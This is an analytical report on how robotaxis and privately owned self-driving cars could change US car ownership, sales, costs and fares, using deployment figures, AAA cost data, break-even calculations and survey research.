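# How self-driving cars would change the car market: ownership, sales, insurance and land use

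## Self-driving cars, who owns them, and the questions a forecast must answer

A self-driving car drives itself, at least within an approved area, with no human driver ready to take over. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of its yearly outlook on electric cars, counts more than 20 cities where such cars already operate commercially as robotaxis, which people hire by the trip. Most of these services are in the United States and China. Nearly everyone else who travels by car still uses one that a household owns or leases and a person drives.

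Cheap and common self-driving cars could change that in two ways. Households could stop owning cars and ride in fleets of vehicles that a company owns or runs and hires out. Or they could buy self-driving cars and use them in ways that ordinary cars don't allow, such as sending the car home to park. Fleets could leave a country with fewer cars, each driven much more, while private self-driving cars could leave it with about as many cars as it has now, each driven further. Carmakers, dealers, insurers and the owners of parking land could all gain or lose depending on which happens.

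### What counts as self-driving

Engineers grade automation on a scale maintained by SAE International, a standards body. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere. The last column in the table below is the important one for the car market.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2, driver assistance | Steers and controls speed, mainly on highways | Watch the road, in most systems with hands on the wheel |
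| "2+", an industry label for the best Level 2 systems | Follows a route hands-free | Stay ready to take full control at once |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself in set conditions, such as dense motorway traffic | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4, full self-driving within limits | Drives itself inside an approved area | Nothing, inside that area |
| 5, full self-driving anywhere | Drives itself on any road | Nothing |

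Only Levels 4 and 5 meet the definition of a self-driving car, and the IEA sees no sign of Level 5 yet. Driver assistance is much more common. About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, up from less than 1% ten years earlier, and Level 2+ reached 10% of new cars in China and 6% in the United States. Readers should check which levels a forecast of "autonomous" car sales counts, because one that includes Level 2 can show large growth even if every car still needs a driver.

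The IEA estimates that the driver accounts for over half of all costs in an ordinary taxi service. A taxi company that buys Level 2 cars still has to pay its drivers. A household gets only a little more from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first such system, let drivers take their eyes off the road at up to 95 km/h and gave them 10 seconds' warning to take over again. Under those conditions a driver can read a message, but can't sleep, sit in the back, or stay at home while the car collects a child from school. At Level 4 the taxi company no longer pays a driver, travellers can ignore the road for the whole trip, and the car can move with nobody aboard.

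Full self-driving makes cheap rides possible but does not guarantee them, because it still needs some labour and adds new costs. The IEA lists sensors, computers, extra maintenance and control centres, and finds that a robotaxi ride still costs more than other ride-hailing in the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed.

Outside China, private buyers may skip Level 3 and go straight from cars that need constant watching to cars that need none, if they get there at all. Level 3 needs costly backup systems, and the maker takes on legal responsibility while the system is driving. Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, from its latest model update in early 2026 in favour of Level 2+, and BMW reportedly plans a similar change. China, by contrast, issued its first local permits for two Level 3 models in 2025.

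### Three cases to keep apart

The first case is today's human-driven private car, including every car with Level 2 or Level 3 equipment. The household pays for the car up front, so one more trip feels cheap. Someone has to spend time driving, and the car stays where its last driver left it.

A household that owns a self-driving car still pays for the vehicle, insurance and a parking space, but it gains time and a car that can run errands alone. Both encourage more driving. People who cannot drive, such as children and some older or disabled people, can also travel without a driver. The household has no obvious reason to own fewer cars, unless one car can drop off a parent and return for the next person.

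With robotaxis, a company buys the cars instead of households. Riders pay by the trip and see the full price each time, which tends to discourage less important trips, while the company has an incentive to keep each vehicle busy. One fleet vehicle can therefore replace several private cars. The number of private cars that households give up for each fleet vehicle added is called the replacement ratio, and much of the disagreement about future car sales is about how large it will be.

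Forecasters who treat privately owned self-driving cars and robotaxis as one category will misjudge their effect on car sales. A self-driving car sold to a household replaces roughly one ordinary car, while a robotaxi might replace several and wear out sooner. A forecast that 40 per cent of new cars will drive themselves is compatible with either case, and so with nearly opposite results for carmakers.

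The cases mix in practice. A household may keep one car and use robotaxis in place of a second. A company may sell the same model to both kinds of buyer, as Tesla has said it intends to do with its two-seat Cybercab. The owner of a fleet also need not be the company that built the driving system. *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange filing by the Chinese self-driving company WeRide, describes a business outside China in which local partners pay for the vehicles and WeRide supplies the technology and remote support.

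### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Nearly all the real-world evidence comes from fleets, and in the United States mostly from the fleet of Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) reported that Waymo aimed to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and served 15 US cities.

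The plan is ambitious, and it comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. In June, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* put the fleet at 3,500. Waymo had thus added about 500 cars in roughly four months, and the year-end goal would require adding another 4,000 in ten weeks. The money makes 20,000 cars plausible, but a forecaster should not count them as already on the road.

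Tesla's driverless service is smaller than Waymo's but has grown faster. In June the company had 69 robotaxis on the Texas state register. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news report on the register, gives Tesla 1,507 by 17 November and Waymo 1,321. Just over half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. But registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced tracker that put Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet at just over 1,300 in early December, fewer than the company had registered in Texas alone. Cybercabs were then serving Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on 10 December.

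Miles driven give a better picture of actual service. In *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, Lambert (2026) compared the companies' own reports. Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel from April to June 2026, while Tesla's best week, in October, was 558,000. The periods differ because Waymo publishes about three months late, so the comparison probably favors Tesla slightly. Tesla has since announced 10 million autonomous miles in total, but as Kothari notes, it is unclear whether that includes trips with a human supervisor. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a supervisor by mid-2026.

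China has several operators of comparable size:

- Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its quarterly filing.
- WeRide had more than 2,300 at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Its total of about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles also takes in other types, such as buses and street sweepers, so a careless reader could nearly double its robotaxi fleet.
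- Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October, including places where it is only testing. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese news report on Baidu's results, gives about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the third quarter, or some 21 million miles. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter.

Waymo, Tesla, Pony.ai and WeRide together had over 10,000 robotaxis by late 2026. The IEA's worldwide figure for 2025 was 8,000. The IEA estimates that there will be 700,000 to 3 million in 2035, concentrated in 40 to 80 cities. It considers robotaxis unlikely to have effects beyond the ride-hailing business before then, because nobody yet knows whether they can compete on cost with owning a car.

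Few Americans have ridden in a self-driving car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 5% had ridden in one and another 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable doing so (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found a slightly higher share of riders, 7%, in the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey of 8,567 adults in February and March. Differences in sampling and wording could easily explain the gap, and both surveys predate most of the year's expansion.

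The Heartbeat survey also shows that early riders are not typical of the population. Among people aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and over. The rate was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have taken a ride, and people in the highest-income households were nearly four times as likely as those in the lowest. A national forecast based on today's riders would rely on the habits of well-paid, well-educated people in a few large cities.

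Pew found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. The ride may have changed some minds, but people who were already comfortable are also the most likely to have booked one. People who are comfortable taking a ride can still be far from ready to sell their own car.

### The US baseline

The United States has about 300 million vehicles. Each year Americans buy about 16 million new ones and drive about 3 trillion miles in light vehicles (cars, vans, sport utility vehicles and pickups). These figures are rounded for easy arithmetic, and vehicle counts vary with what they include, such as heavy trucks. The Federal Highway Administration publishes exact totals for registrations and miles, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis does so for sales.

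The average vehicle covers about 10,000 miles a year, and Americans buy about one new vehicle a year for every 19 on the road.

Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis together make up about one US vehicle in 55,000. They drive perhaps one of every 13,000 miles driven in the country, if Waymo's spring average and Tesla's best week are typical. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars, its fleet will be one vehicle in 15,000. Robotaxis are still too few for any effect on ownership, up or down, to show in national sales figures, so for now a forecast has to rest on calculation.

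### The chain of calculation

The calculation runs in six steps, each using the result of the one before.

1. **Cost per mile.** What does a mile cost in an owned car, and what does it cost in a robotaxi?
2. **Cars given up.** At those prices, how many households would get rid of a car, or not replace it when it wears out?
3. **Vehicle miles.** How far do vehicles travel, whether or not anyone is inside? This includes the trips people still make, any new ones, and the empty miles that robotaxis drive between passengers.
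4. **Fleet size.** How many robotaxis does it take to drive those miles, given how many each can cover in a year and how many people want a ride at the same moment?
5. **Yearly sales.** How often do fleets replace their vehicles, and how many private purchases disappear?
6. **Revenue, insurance and land.** What do the new totals mean for carmakers, for insurers, and for the space that parked cars take up?

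Private self-driving cars mainly affect the third step, because they can add vehicle miles while the number of cars hardly changes. Later steps also affect the first, because a busier robotaxi spreads its purchase price over more miles, which lowers the cost per mile. A careful forecaster therefore goes through the steps more than once.

Suppose a forecaster expects robotaxi rides to cost $1.00 a mile, but the price turns out to be $1.50 because the forecast left out some of the cost of cleaning, remote staff and depots. Suppose also that households would give up 30 million cars at the lower price and 10 million at the higher one. These numbers are invented, except for the baseline of 10,000 miles per car and one sale for every 19 vehicles. For simplicity, assume that people travel as far as before.

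| | Forecast, at $1.00 a mile | Outcome, at $1.50 a mile |
|---|---|---|
| Cars given up | 30 million | 10 million |
| Miles with a passenger that move to robotaxis | 300 billion | 100 billion |
| Vehicle miles, with one empty mile for every two with a passenger | 450 billion | 150 billion |
| Robotaxis in service, at 50,000 miles a year each | 9 million | 3 million |
| New robotaxis a year, if each lasts five years | 1.8 million | 0.6 million |
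| Fall in private car sales a year | 1.6 million | 0.5 million |
| Yearly fares | $300 billion | $150 billion |

The forecast price was 50 cents a mile too low, and the forecast fleet was three times too large. Forecast fare revenue was only twice the actual figure, because the remaining riders paid more per mile. Total car sales rose by 0.2 million a year in the forecast and 0.1 million in the outcome, since new robotaxis roughly offset the lost private sales in both. A carmaker that looked only at total sales might think the forecast was good, but a city that had planned for 21 million fewer vehicles nationwide would have removed too many parking spaces, because the number fell by only 7 million.

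Even the direction of the change in total sales depends on how many miles robotaxis drive empty. If they drive one empty mile for every four with a passenger, instead of one for every two, the $1.00 forecast requires 7.5 million robotaxis and 1.5 million new ones a year, and total sales fall by 0.1 million.

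## Comparing the cost of a mile in an owned car and in a robotaxi

Because owners pay mostly up front and robotaxi riders pay by the trip, owning is cheaper for people who drive a lot. To estimate the mileage above which owning is cheaper, a forecaster needs the owner's fixed cost per year, the owner's running cost per mile, and the robotaxi fare.

### What an owned car costs

Most American comparisons start with figures from AAA, a federation of motoring clubs. AAA's *Your Driving Costs* (2025) put the cost of a new car driven 15,000 miles a year at $11,577, or 77 cents a mile. The 2026 figure is $12,863, or 86 cents a mile. Bradley and Myhre-Nunes list its components in *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?*

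| Average new car | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $4,334 | $4,422 |
| Insurance | $1,694 | $2,098 |
| Finance charges | $1,131 | $1,184 |
| Licence, registration and taxes | $813 | $802 |
| **Fixed cost per year** | **$7,973** | **$8,506** |
| Fuel or electricity, per mile | 13.0¢ | 17.3¢ |
| Maintenance, repairs and tyres, per mile | 11.0¢ | 11.7¢ |
| **Running cost per mile** | **24.0¢** | **29.0¢** |

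Fuel accounts for half of the $1,286 increase and insurance for nearly a third. Greenwich Free Press' *AAA*, a reprint of the club's press release, gives an average gasoline price of $4.15 a gallon, almost 32% more than a year earlier. Owning a car would cost less if gasoline prices fell again. AAA also added electric and hybrid models to its standard vehicle categories in 2026, so some of the change may come from the different mix of cars.

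Costs vary widely around the average. In the 2026 study, a small sedan costs about 62 cents a mile and a half-ton pickup costs $1.10. AAA's list also leaves out parking, which costs many suburban owners nothing and some city residents thousands of dollars a year.

### What a robotaxi costs to run

A robotaxi company pays most of the same bills as a car owner and several more. It buys the car, with its sensors and computers, then charges, insures and repairs it. It rents depots and pays people to clean the seats and to help cars that get stuck. Fares also have to cover the empty miles between passengers and leave a profit.

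Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) estimates that robotaxi depreciation was about 35 cents a mile in 2025 and will fall to about 14 cents by 2035. For a robotaxi that covers 250,000 miles in its life, those figures correspond to purchase prices of $87,500 and $35,000. Chinese robotaxis may already have reached the lower price. Kunde's *Robotaxis* (2026) reports that Baidu's RT6 costs less than $30,000 to build.

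Goldman Sachs also expects each remote supervisor to look after 26 vehicles in 2035, up from six today. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour and each car averages 15 miles an hour, the cost of supervision would fall from 33 cents a mile to about 8 cents.

Waymo's record in California suggests that this is feasible. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 stops needing remote assistance per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. At that rate and speed, someone covering six cars would handle one stop about every two hours, and someone covering 26 cars would handle roughly two an hour. The company still needs enough staff for times when many cars stop at once. Kunde describes one such case in Wuhan in March 2026, when numerous Baidu robotaxis broke down together, some on elevated roads with passengers aboard.

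Goldman Sachs expects the cost per robotaxi mile in the United States to drop below $1 by 2035, as insurance premiums also fall. This figure covers the direct cost of providing rides (cost of goods sold), which normally excludes research and head-office spending.

Estimates that spread all of a company's costs over a small fleet are much higher. McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility* puts the cost at $8.20 per vehicle mile for a typical US city with 1,000 robotaxis, including the costs of each vehicle, each city and the company worldwide. McKinsey thinks this could fall to about $1.30 by 2035 if fleets become large. In Germany, *Producing the Autonomous Vehicle Kilometer*, by the consultancy P3, puts early services at about €3.80 per vehicle-kilometre, or €6.10 a mile. P3 attributes the cost to small scale, cautious remote supervision, and the fixed costs of vehicles,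 software and control centres.

Both estimates depend heavily on fleet size. A control centre that serves 100 cars costs nearly as much as one that serves 500, so early costs per mile are a poor guide to later ones. McKinsey's and Goldman Sachs's figures for 2035 are also closer than they look, because McKinsey's includes more costs.

Idle robotaxis in a large fleet still cost the company money, while an Uber driver who stays at home costs Uber almost nothing. A company might therefore buy only enough robotaxis for ordinary demand and rely on human drivers for the extra rides at the busiest hours. Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared roadways platforms and benefits integrating autonomous travel choices* also predicts that robotaxis will complement human drivers more than replace them, because their fixed costs are so different.

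Kunde writes that two Chinese companies, Baidu and Pony.ai, say they break even on each robotaxi, Baidu in Wuhan and Pony.ai in Guangzhou. They could still be losing money overall, because this measure need not include the cost of developing the driving system. Kunde still puts the cost per kilometre far higher for a robotaxi than for a private car.

### What riders pay

The best public data on fares come from Obi, an app that compares ride prices. Between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, it simulated about 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recent fares below are from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times*, the April 2025 fares from Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber*, and the waiting times from Particle.news' *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap*.

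| Service | Average fare, April 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Average wait, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla | not in the study | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

Waymo rides cost 31% more than Uber rides in April 2025 and 13% more the following winter. The gap narrowed mostly because Uber's average fare rose by $1.89, while Waymo's fell by only 74 cents, so the change is weak evidence that driverless rides are getting cheaper. Sherwood News' *Tesla's robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* adds that the gap nearly disappears on longer trips.

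Tesla's fares are no better as evidence of what a robotaxi mile costs, because its Bay Area cars still had a paid safety monitor aboard. According to Axios, Tesla was probably subsidising rides to win customers, as Uber and Lyft once did, though cheaper sensors may also have helped keep fares low.

Tesla's average fare of $1.99 per kilometre is $3.20 a mile, nearly four times the cost of a mile in a new car. Obi (2026) reports that this is less than half of what its rivals charged, which would put them above $6.40 a mile. This figure may overstate the price of a typical mile, because an average of per-mile prices gives a short trip as much weight as a long one. Dividing Waymo's average fare by its average California trip of 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026 gives about $4.60 a mile. This is a rough estimate because the fares and distances come from different months and partly different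 places.

Prices announced since then show no sign of a collapse:

- Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, planned to start charging in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026, at prices like those of Uber's and Lyft's "comfort" rides. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) notes that these typically cost 20% to 40% more than a standard ride.
- Waymo introduced a membership for frequent riders in June at $29.99 a month. Popa (2026), in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*, lists priority matching, free cancellations and a 10% credit on rides. At Waymo's average Bay Area fare a member needs about 15 rides a month for the credit to cover the fee. Even someone who spends $1,000 a month on rides saves only 7% after the fee.

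### Break-even mileage

Break-even mileage is the yearly mileage above which owning a car costs less than hiring rides. Call the owner's fixed cost per year *F*, the running cost per mile *r*, the fare per mile *p* and the yearly mileage *M*. The owner pays *F* + *rM* a year and the rider pays *pM*. The two are equal when

*M* = *F* / (*p* − *r*)

In words, the owner saves the difference between the fare and the running cost on every mile, and needs enough miles for those savings to pay the fixed cost. With AAA's averages for a new car, the results are:

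| Fare per mile | Break-even, 2025 costs | Break-even, 2026 costs |
|---|---|---|
| $4.60 (Waymo, roughly) | 1,800 miles | 2,000 miles |
| $3.20 (Tesla, winter 2025–26) | 2,700 miles | 2,900 miles |
| $2.00 | 4,500 miles | 5,000 miles |
| $1.00 | 10,500 miles | 12,000 miles |
| $0.70 | 17,300 miles | 20,700 miles |

Robotaxis would have to charge about $1.14 a mile, at 2026 costs, to match the per-mile cost of a new car driven 10,000 miles a year, the US average. That is roughly a quarter of Waymo's current price.

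The lower the fare, the more a further cut raises the break-even mileage. A cut from $4.60 to $2.00 raises it by only 3,000 miles, and few cars travel less than the new break-even point. A further cut from $2.00 to $1.00 raises it by another 7,000 miles, past the average car's mileage. A 30-cent error in forecasting the fare therefore matters little at $4, but near $1 it could change which option is cheaper for millions of households.

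The formula is slightly off because it treats all depreciation as fixed, when a car driven less holds more of its value. In AAA's 2025 tables, yearly depreciation is about $380 lower for a car driven 10,000 miles instead of 15,000. That brings the yearly total at 10,000 miles to $9,995, almost exactly $1.00 a mile, so the break-even point at a $1 fare is closer to 10,000 miles than 10,500.

Published break-even figures can be checked the same way. All About Industries reports that in Washington, D.C., owning a car becomes cheaper than ride-hailing with a driver at 2,000 miles a year, and that robotaxis would raise this threshold to 7,500 miles. With AAA's 2025 costs, those thresholds imply fares of about $4.20 and $1.30 a mile. The $1.30 fare is almost the same as the cost per mile that McKinsey projects for 2035, so the 7,500-mile threshold seems to describe a robotaxi service about a decade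 from now that makes no profit. A reader who applied it to today's fares would greatly overestimate how many people could save money by selling a car.

### Choices that change the answer

**New or used.** AAA's figures are for a new car, and many owners drive something older and cheaper. Bradley and Myhre-Nunes give average monthly payments of $765 for a new car and $542 for a used one, but those figures leave out owners who have finished paying. In an invented example, an old car has no loan, fixed costs of $2,500 a year, and running costs of 37 cents a mile because it needs more repairs. Robotaxis would be cheaper only if its owner drove less than about 1,500 miles a year at a fare of $2 a mile, 4,000 at $1, or 7,600 at 70 cents. Households with old cars would save the least money by switching, which comparisons with new cars don't show.

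Paying $200 a month for a parking space adds $2,400 a year to the fixed costs of owning a car. With AAA's 2026 figures, that raises the break-even point from 5,000 to 6,400 miles a year at a fare of $2 a mile, and from 12,000 to 15,400 at $1. At the same fare, someone in central San Francisco could therefore have a reason to sell a car when someone in a suburb would not.

A household that already has a car pays only 29 cents to run it for one more mile, plus perhaps 8 cents in lost resale value. A robotaxi at 70 cents a mile costs less than the 86-cent average for a new car, but nearly twice as much as driving a car the household already has. Cheap robotaxis can therefore give people a good reason to get rid of a car but still attract few trips from those who keep theirs. Forecasts of whether people keep a car should use the full cost, while forecasts of how often they leave it at home should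 use the running cost.

Robotaxi riders would pay a fare that includes the operator's profit, but forecasters often compare the cost of owning a car with the operator's cost alone. Goldman Sachs expects gross margins of 30% to 50% for a company that builds and runs its own fleet. At those margins, a mile that costs the company $1.00 would sell for $1.43 to $2.00, and the mileage above which owning a car is cheaper would fall from 12,000 to between 5,000 and 7,500.

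A robotaxi company pays for every mile its cars drive, while riders pay only for the miles they ride. The cost per mile ridden is therefore the cost per vehicle mile divided by the share of miles driven with a passenger. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider, so a cost of $1.00 per vehicle mile would become $1.92 per mile ridden. With a 30% margin, the fare would rise to $2.74 and the break-even mileage would fall to about 3,500. With 20% empty miles and a 10% margin, the same $1.00 would become a fare of $1.39, with a break-even mileage of 7,700. A forecast of "a dollar a mile" can thus imply very different results for car ownership, depending partly on whether it refers to vehicle miles or miles ridden.

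Some transport economists also measure the cost per passenger mile, which halves when two people ride together. This measure is useful for pooled rides between strangers, but a family of four can share an owned car as easily as a robotaxi, so the comparison should count passengers the same way for both.

A robotaxi rider spends time waiting for the car but does not have to drive it. Suppose a person values waiting time at $18 an hour and would pay $6 an hour to avoid driving. Waymo's average wait in the Obi study then costs $1.72 per trip. Not having to drive is worth about $1.00 on a 4.25-mile trip at 25 miles an hour, which is less than the cost of the wait, but $4.80 on a 20-mile trip at the same speed. The rider would also save any time spent looking for a parking space.

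The value of time also affects the choice between services. In Obi's study, Tesla rides were $7.30 cheaper than Lyft rides on average, but the wait was about ten minutes longer. Someone who valued waiting time at more than about $43 an hour would have done better with Lyft. A larger fleet usually shortens waits, but the company has to spread the expense of the extra cars over its riders. The best-known estimates of low robotaxi costs, which come from Zurich, depend on how researchers handle this trade-off.

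### How low could fares go?

Transport researchers in Zurich and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disagree about whether fleets can compete with owned cars on price. In *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services* (2017, published in *Transport Policy* in 2018), Bösch, Becker and colleagues in Zurich compared the costs of taxis, private cars and public transport once no vehicle needs a driver. They found that buses and trains would still be cheaper where many people travel together, as in dense cities, and that shared vehicles would serve other trips more efficiently.

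Later work by the team of Kay Axhausen, who co-wrote the paper, estimated the cost of such a service. EE World's *Driverless vehicles may lead to traffic congestion in cities* describes a simulation in which 3,000 automated taxis served Zurich for 0.56 Swiss francs a kilometre, about the same as a private car and a fifth of the 2.73 francs a conventional taxi costs. Too small a fleet put customers off, and too large a fleet was too expensive. Another Zurich simulation, *Simulation of price, customer behaviour and system impact*, found that customers would accept average waits of about four minutes at a price of 0.75 francs a kilometre, which covered the operator's costs. That is a third higher than the first estimate, which gives some idea of how much such figures depend on their assumptions.

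Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019) reported an early finding by Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez of MIT that a robotaxi mile in San Francisco would cost three times as much as a mile in an older owned car. General Motors hoped at the time that removing the driver would cut the cost of ride-hailing from about $3 a mile to about $1. Nunes and Hernandez replied that carmakers assumed their vehicles would be busier than those of real taxi services, and that carmakers had to count the cost of people overseeing the cars remotely.

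*Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020) calculated what it would take for robotaxi fares to match the cost of an owned car. Utilisation would have to rise from 52% to 100%, and profit fall from 27 cents a mile to 17. No taxi service can reach 100%, because every passenger would have to get out exactly where and when the next one wanted to get in. Fares could also match the cost of an owned car if passengers shared rides and the average number of people aboard rose from 1.67 to 2.2. The average would have to reach 2.92 for fares to undercut owned cars.

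Current fares are much closer to what Nunes and Hernandez expected than to the Zurich simulation, in which an automated taxi costs a fifth as much as a taxi with a driver. In San Francisco, a Waymo ride cost more than an Uber. Nunes and Hernandez's assumption about utilisation also looks fairly accurate. Just over 52% of Waymo's California miles had a passenger aboard in the third quarter of 2026, and the share of time with a passenger could be lower still, since cars also spend time parked between rides. The profits they thought unrealistic look modest compared with Goldman Sachs's forecast, but that forecast is of gross margin, which also has to cover research and head-office costs.

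Their point about remote staff looks weaker. If each of Waymo's assistance stops took ten minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, the help would cost about 2.5 cents a mile. Waiting time, roadside crews and customer service would add to this, but the total per mile could still fall as fleets grow. Owning a car has also become more expensive since 2020, so its cost is easier for robotaxis to match.

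The Zurich estimates could still be right about a mature service despite high fares. They are for a fleet that is large enough for its city and sells rides at cost, and no US company is in that position. Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars in the Bay Area when Obi collected its data, and it competed with services that have to pay drivers. Obi found that riders will pay extra for the novelty of a robotaxi. As long as they do, Waymo can keep the savings from cheaper vehicles instead of lowering fares. Fares are likely to approach costs only when several robotaxi companies compete in the same city.

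Even at Zurich prices, Bösch and colleagues expected many cars to stay in private hands. Cleaning could make shared fleets less efficient than people assumed, and each extra trip in a private car would still be cheap. They also thought households would accept the high fixed costs of a car even more readily than today if it could drive itself. Goldman Sachs argues that hardware cheap enough for $1 rides would also be cheap enough for households to buy.

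## Estimating how many households would give up a car

A household that could save money by selling its car and using robotaxis may still keep the car. Break-even mileage compares the cost of trips, but a parked car also has value because it is available if a child falls ill at night or the trains stop running. The household will sell only if the saving exceeds that value. To estimate how many cars households would give up, a forecaster therefore needs a give-up rate, which is the share of households that would give up a car at a given fare and waiting time.

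### What a car is worth apart from its trips

For *The value of car ownership and use in the United States* (2021), Moody, Farr and colleagues surveyed people online in Chicago, Dallas, Seattle and Washington, D.C., in June and July 2020. Respondents chose between keeping access to their car for a year and giving it up for a randomly varied sum of money. On average, they would have needed $11,197 to give it up. Somers's MIT article about the survey, *Car access more than tripled in value during early COVID-19*, gives the sample as 4,022 people and the average yearly cost of a household's cars as $9,300.

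The researchers then added a free ride-hailing service, available everywhere, that would replace every car trip. Respondents still wanted about $6,500 a year to give up the car, according to Streetsblog USA's *The Real Reason Why Drivers Are Convinced They Can’t Do Without Cars* (2020), which reported the results before the paper came out. Owning the car thus accounted for about 58% of its value, and using it accounted for the rest.

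This is a much harder test for robotaxis than break-even mileage. An average owner who sells saves $9,300 a year but loses benefits of ownership worth $6,500, which leaves $2,800 to spend on rides. If the car covered 10,000 miles a year, robotaxis could charge no more than 28 cents a mile, well below even optimistic fare forecasts. But some households get little from ownership beyond the trips, and they matter most at first because they would sell at a much higher fare.

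The $6,500 is probably too high as a guide to ordinary times. Nobody in the survey had to hand over a car, and people tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The survey also took place early in the pandemic. People wanted $3,300 to give up their car for a month of the pandemic, compared with $933 for a normal month, and worry about the pandemic may have raised their answers about normal times too. The questions were also about each person's main car, so we can learn little from the answers about the value of a second one.

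### Reasons for keeping a car

Parents can leave a child seat fitted in their own car, but with a robotaxi they would have to bring and fit the seat, then remove it and carry it around at their destination, unless the company supplied one. Owners also keep things in the boot, and Wadud and Chintakayala (2021), in *To own or not to own*, mention golf bags and children's scooters. They add that occasional long trips, such as family holidays, can strongly influence which car people choose to own. A household could rent a car for those trips, though many others would want one on the same weekends.

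Rural rides are expensive because a robotaxi may have to drive a long way empty to reach each passenger. If it drives ten miles to collect someone who is going five, it covers three miles for every mile ridden. At a cost of $1 per vehicle mile, the company would need at least $3 per mile ridden to cover its costs, even if the next passenger were waiting at the drop-off point.

Commuters want cars at about the same time. L.E.K. Consulting's *Robotaxis and Their Long-Term Effect on Car Ownership* (2023) uses hourly Uber and Lyft trips in San Francisco to show how sharply demand rises and falls over a day. L.E.K. expects robotaxi companies to charge more at the peaks, as ride-hailing companies do. Even if the average fare is low, commuters may therefore pay more.

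*Robotaxi on the Road* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group study of China, found that robotaxis took about 11 minutes to arrive. Someone who waited that long twice a day, 230 days a year, would lose 84 hours a year, worth about $1,500 at $18 an hour. People who must be at work by eight also care about the longest wait of the month, which can be much longer than the average.

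Some of the attachment to cars has little to do with practical needs. Joanna Moody told Streetsblog USA that social status, privacy and emotional ties all play a part, and called car ownership "a security blanket". People who dislike driving can feel this attachment too. Soto, Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2023), in *Urban Mobility in the Age of Automation*, analysed a 2019 survey of 3,723 Californians to find out why some would rather own a self-driving car than use shared ones. The strongest factor was how much respondents expected to enjoy the ride, measured by whether they said they would like to rest or watch the scenery and whether they would miss driving.

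A robotaxi company can reduce several of these obstacles. It can put child seats in some of its cars, and a larger fleet will shorten waits. It can do much less about long distances in rural areas, and nothing for people who want to leave belongings such as golf clubs in the car overnight.

### The only car, the second car and the next car

The households most likely to give up their only car live in cities, drive little, pay for parking and have decent public transport for days when robotaxis are scarce. Consistent with this, Somers reports that people in the MIT survey were more willing to give up their car if they lived in a one-car household in an urban area, used the car less for daily travel, or had an employer that subsidised transit or offered carpools.

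Giving up a second car is easier than giving up an only car, because the household still has one for holidays, heavy shopping and emergencies. It needs a robotaxi only when two people want to be in different places at once. L.E.K. Consulting expects households with two or more cars to consider replacing at least one with robotaxis if these become cheaper than today's ride-hailing. It concludes that robotaxis may have little effect on ownership while they operate mainly in city centres, where many households have no car to give up, and that ownership could fall faster once they reach the suburbs.

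L.E.K. supports the argument with maps of population and car ownership in London, but gives no household data on who would sell. The logic is sensible, but it probably overstates how easy second cars are to replace. In many families the second car takes another adult to work every morning, when robotaxis are busiest. The best candidates for replacement are cars that do few miles, such as one that a retired couple uses twice a week or one that a family kept after a child left home. Some families could also share one self-driving car of their own, without using robotaxis.

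Putting off the next car purchase is easier than selling a car the household already owns. The owner of a working car has already paid for most of it, so selling it brings in only the remaining resale value and saves little more than the running costs and insurance. When the gearbox fails or the lease ends, the household faces the full price of a replacement and has a reason to try robotaxis for a few months first. People who have just moved to a city, or who have never owned a car, can also try robotaxis before buying, without having to sell anything.

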